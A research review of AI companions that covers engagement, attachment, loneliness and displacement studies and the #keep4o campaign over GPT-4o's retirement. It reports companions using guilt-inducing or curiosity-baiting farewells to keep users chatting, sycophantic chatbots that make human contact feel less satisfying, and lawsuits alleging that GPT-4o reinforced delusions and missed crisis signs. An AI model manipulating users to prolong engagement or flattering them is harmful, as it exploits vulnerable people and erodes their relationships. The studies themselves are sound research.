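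De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five kept people chatting longer. The most effective, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, raised the average number of messages sent after the goodbye from 0.23 to 3.6 and the time spent chatting from 16 seconds to 98. The increase in messages is evidently the basis for the paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement.

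The hint worked by making people curious, and the other replies worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a second experiment, the hint was just as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

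These experiments show that a companion can delay a person's exit without giving them anything they enjoy. But staying 80 seconds longer is not dependence, and the participants had only just met the companion. In a further experiment, people who read needy or coercive farewells were more inclined to quit the app, though someone who has loved a companion for a year might respond by staying. The hint about one more thing did not make people more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did, so a company could use it with little risk of losing customers.

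### Liking an AI less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how attachment changes over time. In a randomised trial, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested an idea from addiction research that people can keep wanting something after they have come to like it less.

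The researchers needed chatbots that differed in warmth and little else, so they made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponded to seeking a relationship, through humour, personal disclosures and simulated emotion, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote.

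Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version of the AI each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. "Liking" was how engaging and likeable participants found the AI, and "wanting" was how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. Participants rated both on scales from 0 to 100.

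In the first conversation, people found the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the month, people were about 6 points sadder at parting from the warm versions, and their sadness grew faster than it did with the cold ones. People also felt less and less understood, and the month of warm conversation did not measurably improve their mental health. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest version put some people off.

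Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants. Another 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of developing dependence. Because that 23% includes people who talked to cold versions, the difference between versions is more informative. The trial implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when warmth was combined with personal topics.

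However, sadness at parting is closer to attachment than to dependence, and it rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. Participants followed a schedule of sessions, so the trial could not show whether anyone would have struggled to cut down. It does show that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, which is a reason to worry about longer use.

The feeling may not last either. Suh and colleagues followed up with people from an earlier experiment, which had asked some of them to have emotional conversations with AI every day for five weeks. A year later, the researchers found no reliable difference between that group and the other participants, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

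Kirk and colleagues also cast some doubt on the third step towards dependence, accumulated history. People noticed when the AI had access to earlier chats, but this had little effect on their attachment. Four weeks may be too short for a history to matter. Or a warm manner may be enough to create the impression of a history, since people whose AI had no memory still found the warm versions more personalised.

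### What a group might add

A group can also keep people involved. Algesheimer, Dholakia and Herrmann (2005), in *The Social Influence of Brand Community*, surveyed members of European car clubs. Members who identified strongly with their club were more engaged with it, but they also felt more normative community pressure, the sense that the group demanded certain behaviour or opinions. This pressure led to reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom seems to be restricted. For example, a member who loved the Sunday drives might begin to resent having to attend every one. The findings come from a statistical model of survey answers, so they are consistent with this sequence of causes but don't prove it.

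Applied to AI companions, the car-club findings suggest that a group could deepen its members' dependence by praising devotion. If forum members admire someone who stayed up all night restoring a companion after an update, another member who wants a week's break may feel disloyal. This pressure could also backfire, because a member who resents it might give up both the forum and the companion.

The rival prediction is that a group limits dependence, because its members provide human company and can tell each other to get some sleep or point out that a companion is behaving badly. Something like this happened after one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, when a participant posted the chatbot's farewell on Reddit. Others called such messages clingy or possessive and compared them to bad relationships. But these commenters were people who take part in online studies, and a forum of devoted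 users might have found the same message touching.

The evidence on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI fits both predictions. Members often help one another and seldom post warnings. Advice on restoring a companion's personality may spare members much distress, but it may also keep them in a relationship they were close to leaving.

None of these studies distinguishes between the two predictions. Kirk, Suh, De Freitas and their colleagues measured individuals. Namvarpour and colleagues read forum posts but did not measure how the forums affected the people who posted, and Chen and Hiniker did not compare group members with non-members.

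### How to test the two predictions

People who join forums are probably more attached to begin with, so comparing them with other users would not show whether joining increases attachment. A better study would recruit adults who have had an AI companion for several months but belong to no companion group, and randomly assign them to one of four conditions.

| Condition | Contact with people | What the group encourages |
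|---|---|---|
| Companion forum whose moderators feature stories of devotion | Yes | Devotion |
| Companion forum whose moderators feature advice on breaks and balance | Yes | Moderation |
| Forum about an unrelated hobby | Yes | Nothing about AI |
| No new group | No | Nothing |

If praise deepens dependence, people in the first forum should do worse than those in the second. If human contact helps, people in the hobby forum should do better than people in no group. If advice helps as well, people in the second forum should do better than those in the hobby forum. More than one of these predictions could be right, in which case the effect of a real forum would depend on its mixture of praise, company and advice.

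Researchers would survey users every month for at least six months, asking about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and missed work. Each survey would also measure attachment and group pressure separately. Researchers could also invite everyone to spend three days without the companion. Trying and failing is a sign of dependence, but people who decline may just not want a break. The analysis would have to include people who quit their forum, since reactance may have driven them out.

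If 6% of people without a group scored high for dependence, the study would need about 1,200 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9%. Recruiting heavy users, among whom problems are presumably more common, would reduce that number. But it would also make the first forum harder to justify, because that forum is meant to encourage devotion and these users may already be struggling. Researchers would have to exclude anyone in crisis, keep the encouragement mild and stop if members began to do badly. These precautions might lead the study to underestimate the effect of a forum that puts real pressure on its members.

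## Do AI companions and their communities displace other relationships?

Regular use of AI probably displaces a little human contact for the average adult, though talking with an AI companion can temporarily relieve loneliness. The best evidence comes from trials published in 2026 that assigned people to use AI or to give it up. Most participants were not looking for a companion, so the effect on devoted users is less certain. None of these studies measured how joining a companion forum affects a person's other relationships.

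### Three hypotheses

The displacement hypothesis is that AI takes time, attention or requests for help that would otherwise go to people. The compensation hypothesis is that people turn to AI because they are already lonely. The complement hypothesis is that AI adds to or supports a person's relationships with other people, for instance when a man uses it to rehearse an apology before he phones his sister.

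| Hypothesis | Expected order of events | If researchers give people a companion | If people give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | AI use rises, then human contact falls | Less time with people, and probably more loneliness | More time with people |
| Compensation | Loneliness rises, then AI use rises | No particular prediction | No particular prediction |
| Complement | AI use rises, and human contact holds steady or grows | Less loneliness, with no loss of contact | More loneliness, or less contact |

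Compensation explains why people start using AI companions, while the other two concern what happens next, so more than one can be true. A man whose friends have moved away may start using a companion because he is lonely, and then feel less need to make new friends.

All three hypotheses are compatible with users being lonelier than non-users. Suppose lonely people average 70 on a 100-point loneliness scale, everybody else averages 40, and only the lonely get a companion. If it lowers their average to 60, they are still 20 points lonelier than the others, and a survey would make a helpful product look harmful. The same problem affects Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports that users with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions have lower well-being. The companions may have lowered these users'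 well-being, or it may have been low already.

### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested short-term relief by randomly assigning people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after either kind of chat, enough to move an average person past roughly ten others in a group of 100 ranked by loneliness. YouTube had no clear effect, and people who did nothing became lonelier. But the groups were small, with 54 people in the AI group and 46 in the human one, and a stranger online is a much lower standard of comparison than a friend.

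In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week and were less lonely after each session than before it. Their loneliness also declined over the week, but so did that of 362 people who only answered a daily questionnaire. The researchers compared the two groups using the companion users' scores from right after a chat, so the comparison doesn't show whether the relief lasted until the next day. Testing that would have required the scores from just before a chat.

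### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

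In the March 2025 version of the paper, these assignments made little difference. People using either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those using text, and people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice. The coefficients were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

The more worrying results concern how long people chose to talk, which the researchers did not assign. The average was about five minutes a day, but the range was from one minute to nearly 28. People who talked for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start.

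That adjustment can't account for what happened during the month. Suppose two women begin equally lonely, and in the second week one of them loses her partner. She starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night and finishes the month lonelier than the other woman. In the data, it looks as if the talking made her lonelier. The result for heavy use therefore fits compensation as well as it fits displacement.

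The randomised part of the trial can show cause, but it only compared different ways of using ChatGPT. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot.

### Trials with a group that did not use AI

The largest trial to include such a group followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the trial, which was reported in a working paper from CESifo, a Munich-based economics network. Half the participants had personal conversations with AI chatbots, and the others carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They also ate more meals alone and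 spent less time in person with friends and family.

Displacement predicts this pattern, and compensation can't explain it because the researchers decided who used a chatbot. It is less clear which part of the experience caused it. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that the conversations might sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. If so, keeping a daily diary about one's troubles might have a similar effect.

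Trials that gave the comparison group another daily task have found no such harm. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal. After two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student were less lonely, and chatting with the AI was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that texting reduced loneliness by around nine percent.

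Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found that using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily miss an effect like the one in France, which took 12,000 people to establish.

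Two trials give some support to the idea that personal conversation is part of the problem. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics slightly increased loneliness, and Kirk and colleagues found that discussing personal matters with AI for a month left people in slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics with it for the same period. The AI's warmth, by contrast, had no discernible effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

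The chatbots used in all these trials may be poor substitutes for people's own companions. *How AI Companionship Develops* partly addresses this objection. It surveyed 303 existing companion users, then had 110 of them talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of the chatbot moved closer to their perceptions of their own companions. A month-long trial may therefore imitate real companion use fairly well for such people. The study did not test whether they saw less of their friends.

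### What happens when people stop using AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about four others in a group of 100. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Their working time did not measurably differ, and their mood did not improve.

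Few of these people used AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of conversation topics were relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had stopped asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. People can thus lose human contact to AI without feeling attached to it, because they no longer need to talk to somebody to get an answer.

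However, only about 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have expected to become more sociable. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness remained among the roughly 70% who answered the follow-up.

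### The same amount of contact, enjoyed less

AI might also change how satisfying people find each other's company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that readily affirmed people's views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. A three-week trial had 1,364 participants, including some with other chatbots or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

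Users of the affirming chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but were less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the affirming chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and were more likely to feel they had already discussed it enough.

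These results suggest how displacement might begin. For example, a woman who has told her AI companion about an argument at work may still meet her friend, but find the friend's questions tiresome and avoid the subject. If that happened often, she might eventually stop going, although three weeks was too short to find out. The comparison also tests flattery, so it doesn't show that a companion willing to disagree would have the same effect.

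### Studies lasting months

Longer studies mostly observe people instead of assigning them to use AI. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants completed up to four surveys and that 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time.

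Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. People who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. The first result also appeared with a broader measure of social connection, but the second appeared only with a single question about isolation. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

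*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use the companion product Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Both links were weak, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, but they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey. Someone whose friends had moved away during the year would fit the data as well as someone who had neglected their friends. The sample had also changed, because the most intensive users at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, while unhappier people were more likely to return.

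A study compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' public Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. The researcher Talayeh Aledavood says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that companions make human relationships seem more demanding and that, eventually, "people stop reaching out". But Reddit posts are poor evidence of whether someone has stopped contacting friends.

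The most encouraging long study involved severely lonely Chinese students. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that those who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months, and that their loneliness fell more than that of students who received standard psychological support. The Replika users also became less socially anxious, which could make it easier for them to approach people. If the two groups were similar at the start, this is good evidence for the complement hypothesis.

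This result need not contradict the French trial. The same product might help severely lonely people and make others slightly lonelier, because someone who already eats every meal alone has little company for AI to displace, whereas an average adult has shared dinners and phone calls to lose. A trial would have to recruit both groups to test this explanation.

Research on older people is inconclusive. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness and social isolation improved among those given an AI care robot compared with the others. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness. Its margin of error was wide enough to include both a large benefit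 and a large harm.

### Loneliness and the love of possessions

Consumer researchers had studied a similar problem with objects. In *Truly, Madly, Deeply* (2011), John Lastovicka and Nancy Sirianni examined people who loved particular possessions, such as cars, computers, bicycles and guns. Love for a possession was associated with loneliness and a lack of social ties, while merely having a good opinion of it was not. Lastovicka and Sirianni suggested that the possession partly made up for missing company. Their data could not show whether the loneliness came first.

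In *Bidirectional Dynamics of Materialism and Loneliness* (2013), Rik Pieters used data on more than 2,500 consumers over six years to study whether materialism leads to loneliness or the reverse. Loneliness increased materialism more than materialism increased loneliness. People who treated possessions as a measure of success or a remedy for unhappiness became lonelier over time, and loneliness strengthened both attitudes. But loneliness decreased among people who simply enjoyed having and using things.

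If AI companions work in a similar way, a person's reasons for using one should matter more than the hours spent. A man who opens the app whenever he feels worthless would be at greater risk of loneliness than one who spends just as long on a pirate story because it is fun. Someone who measures their worth by a companion's devotion might resemble the consumers who valued possessions as a sign of success. None of the AI studies above tested these predictions, but in Suh and colleagues' one-year follow-up, emotional use predicted later problems better than frequency did, which is consistent with them.

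### The forum as human contact

A companion forum is mostly people talking to each other, so it could affect loneliness in the opposite way from the companion itself. A member who asks how to restore a companion's memory and gets three friendly replies has had more human contact that evening than someone who only used the app.

The UBC trial offers some indirect support, since texting with a stranger made students less lonely. But those students exchanged messages with the same person every day. On a forum, a newcomer may get a reply from someone they never hear from again, or no reply at all, so any benefit is likely to go mainly to regulars.

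If the companion makes members slightly lonelier and the forum makes them slightly less lonely, researchers who compare members with non-users might find no difference and wrongly conclude that neither has any effect. They would need to separately record time with the companion, time messaging other members and time with everyone else. Counting only in-person contact, as Zhang and colleagues did, would miss a close friendship between two members who live in different countries.

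A forum could also displace older relationships. Members who spend time comforting strangers whose companions have changed may have more people to talk to but see less of their family and others they already knew. And if a friendship depends on having a companion, a member who gives up the companion may also lose the friend.

### Partners, families and offline friends

Many companion users are not single. In Zhang and colleagues' first survey, 59% of the Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship, and single people did not go on to use chatbots significantly more intensively than the others. For users who have partners, the main question is how AI affects that relationship.

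There is very little evidence about how AI companions affect the people users live with. The trials and long-term studies described here questioned only the users. Users may not notice that they have become less attentive, and those who keep a companion secret can't say how their partner would feel about it. The relatives in the Human Line support group have seen the effects firsthand, but they joined because something had gone badly wrong.

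Improvements in a user's mood don't show whether an AI companion is displacing other relationships. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research suggesting that companions can improve a person's mental health and harm their relationships at the same time. A husband who takes his worries to an AI companion every night may sleep better but no longer tell his wife anything, or he may become calmer and easier to live with.

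Zhang and colleagues point out that displacement also affects people who never use AI, since whoever would have spent that hour with the user loses company too. Some of the harm would then fall on people not included in any of these studies. Measuring it would mean surveying both members of a couple, or two close friends, before one of them starts using an AI companion and again several months later.

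## Why did users campaign to keep GPT-4o?

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o because many of them liked its manner or felt attached to it, and because OpenAI withdrew it without giving them a say. The campaign began in August 2025 under the hashtag #keep4o on X, and some supporters were still posting in October 2026. The campaign is unusually well documented, but the people who posted were probably a small fraction of the model's users. Supporters also have to address evidence that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs that a user was in danger.

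### From launch to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used OpenAI's announcements and release notes to calculate that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Excluding the original ChatGPT model, no other had been the default for so long, so people had plenty of time to get used to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
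| April 2025 | OpenAI rolls back an update that made the model too flattering and agreeable |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT; within days OpenAI restores it for paying customers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces, then confirms, that some sensitive chats will switch to another model |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
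| 3 April 2026 | Organisations lose it in their customised versions of ChatGPT |

Most users had no warning of the August removal. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. After the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" of any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

From September, someone who had selected the restored GPT-4o and began to talk about a bereavement might get the next reply from a different model. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but for people attached to GPT-4o it meant their companion could change in the middle of a difficult conversation.

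In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety as a reason. Individual users got 15 days' notice, and organisations got about nine weeks' notice before losing GPT-4o in customised versions, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI later gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

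GPT-4o remained in OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use the company's models in their own software, so a determined user could still reach it. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had been updated to match ChatGPT's. Wu found no dated copy of that version, and the newest copy still available was from November 2024. Anyone attached to GPT-4o as it was in late 2025 could therefore get only an older version.

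API access to GPT-4o is also temporary. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the original May 2024 version would be removed on 23 October 2026. The remaining versions are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### Friendship, work and rights

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written in the first nine days of the campaign, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post by hand. About 27% expressed relational attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend or mourning it. About 13% expressed reliance on the model for practical purposes, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten codes.

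The 13% figure for instrumental dependency probably overstates practical reliance, because Lai's codebook includes feeling respected, validated and understood in that category. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity, while another 143 received the code for those feelings.

Practical losses could still be serious. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that user, a new model with Rui's name and instructions would not have replaced him.

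Lai thinks this helps explain why few posters talked about moving to another service. If a companion can exist only on one company's model, the only way to keep it is to persuade the company to continue offering that model. The Spiralists, who moved their personas from ChatGPT to rival models, had less need to protest.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model led people to talk about rights. Software searched each post for phrases about losing that choice, and separately for language about rights, consent and having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned the lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Talk of grief and friendship was not reliably more common in posts that mentioned the lost choice.

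Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also used rights language. Only six of the 41 posts that described the loss of choice in plainer terms did, the same rate as in the rest of the sample. The near-doubling therefore depends almost entirely on the 31 strongly worded posts. A few people may have written many of these, since ten accounts produced 28% of the sample. The result fits reactance, but it could also mean that angry people use several kinds of strong language at once.

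### Eight months of posts

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to code the posts. It classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to code, and 22,879 of those as containing a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
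|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 37% |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

The shares cover only posts with a stated reason, and they add up to more than 100% because a post could have two. Trust and relational continuity accounts for 37% of these posts, but about 15% of all codable posts.

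Many posters wanted more than the model's return. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions, answer complaints or take responsibility for the effects. In 42%, they asked it to restore or maintain access to the model. In about 21%, they objected to interference with how the model behaved, such as rerouting, and in only 1% did they seek compensation or a similar remedy.

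Only 2% of codable posts were mainly about alternatives. That fits Lai's account of companions tied to one model, but the hashtag also selects for people who had not moved on, since someone who had happily switched to Claude would have little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

Wu had only partly checked the coding. On a test sample of 200 posts, one human coder's labels for the six main reasons agreed moderately to substantially with the majority label from five language models, with scores between 0.52 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wu had not yet run the same tests on demands or main topics, so the 46% and 2% figures are less certain than those for reasons.

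### How many users did the posters represent?

OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1% represented. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 100,000 of them would have chosen GPT-4o, about 16 times the number of accounts that posted under the hashtag in eight months. ChatGPT almost certainly had more than 100 million daily users, so the posters were probably a small minority even of the people still using GPT-4o.

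The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of how many people cared. Since August 2025 only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o, yet the figure appears to be a share of all users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. A daily figure also misses people who used GPT-4o once a week, and anyone who had already stopped using it because of the rerouting. But some of those counted may only have left an old setting unchanged.

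Posts show which arguments supporters made and which came up often, but not what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to it, because they leave out people who didn't mind the change or who grieved in private. Even if that share was small, the loss could still have affected many people. A hundred thousand users would barely change the usage figures of a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

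### Community, brand public or consumer protest?

The campaign was mainly a consumer protest. In Lai's sample, 598 posts were replies, and almost half went to Altman (39%) or OpenAI (10%). No other account received more than about 3%. Most of the demands in Wu's sample were also ones that only OpenAI could grant.

The campaign was more than a brand public, in which many people post about the same thing without lasting ties or a shared identity. Supporters wrote as "we", and Wu classified 11% of codable posts as mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. Of the posts with a demand, 13% objected to stigma, including descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, which also suggests a shared identity. 量子位 quotes a supporter who counted the months since the model's first removal and since its retirement, and wrote that "we" were still there every day and that this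 was not an illness.

There is less evidence of a community. More than half of the accounts in Lai's sample posted only once in the nine days, while 50 posted more than five times. Those 50 may have been regulars who knew one another or determined individuals who each wrote to Altman. Lai did not check whether the same people kept replying to each other, and Wu excluded replies.

Unlike the classic brand communities, which opposed rival brands, #keep4o supporters were fighting the company that made the model they loved. Some hostility also came from inside OpenAI. In November 2025, an employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, in a post since deleted, "I hope it dies soon."

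Ownership explains much of the difference. People who owned a Newton could keep using it after Apple discontinued it, but GPT-4o's users had no copy of the model to run, so they would lose it unless they persuaded OpenAI to keep it available.

### The supporters' case

Supporters' most personal argument is that GPT-4o did them good. One wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression", and others described it as a calm, non-judgemental presence. There is no reason to doubt that they felt helped, but their posts can't show whether they would have recovered anyway or whether a newer model would have helped as much. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which used a different model, found no measurable improvement in average mental health after a month of warm conversation, though some participants could still have benefited a great deal.

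Others argued as customers that they had paid for a choice of models and OpenAI had taken it away. OpenAI strengthened this argument by restoring GPT-4o for paying customers and then promising plenty of notice. The fifteen days' notice it gave is hard to reconcile with that promise. Still, a monthly subscription does not normally guarantee permanent access to one model, and OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people used. The argument supports a longer notice period more than it supports permanent access.

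The argument from disability may be strong, but it has the least evidence behind it. Wu's public value category combines accessibility with several other concerns, so the number of posts about disability is unknown. A later petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes the planned retirement of an older voice feature on 11 December 2026 and explicitly lists accessibility among the reasons customers depend on it. A blind user who has learned to work by ear with one voice has a practical reason to object, whether or not they feel affection for it.

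An autistic user might make a similar argument for GPT-4o if they find its manner predictable and have to start again with each new model. Researchers would have to ask disabled users directly to judge how many people are in that position, and neither Lai nor Wu did.

### The lawsuits

OpenAI's retirement notice did not cite safety, but the company had already said in August 2025 that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

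By then, families and users were preparing more serious accusations. *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles in November 2025, alleges that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' briefing *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases be coordinated. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o.

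The coordinated case is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The litigation has spread beyond one model. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida filed one in June. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and cite its models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that it was trying to make users dependent. Tech Justice Law filed four more private suits on 14 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group expects these suits to join the San Francisco proceeding.

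These are allegations, and a lawsuit can't show how often harm occurs. They describe experiences at one extreme, while the grateful posts under #keep4o describe those at the other. Both sets of accounts could be true, because a model could comfort thousands of people and fail a few of them catastrophically.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Supporters often said that GPT-4o's successors were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness, panic attacks and self-harm, each with ten scripted user messages. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. Another AI system scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

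| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection (noticing danger and responding to it) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety (avoiding harmful or overconfident advice) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing a crisis but less cautious about giving advice, and both differences were statistically reliable.

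GPT-4o did much worse at some points in a conversation than it did on average. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm confides in the chatbot. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and in two of the five runs it did not recognise the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. But the newer model's advice to a user having panic attacks scored 7.64 for safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o's.

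Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what they missed. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies, which were less consistent, were occasionally strikingly understanding, and that people remembered those moments. This is speculative, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, yet few users became devoted to it. They answer that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini, which may be right, but nobody has tested it.

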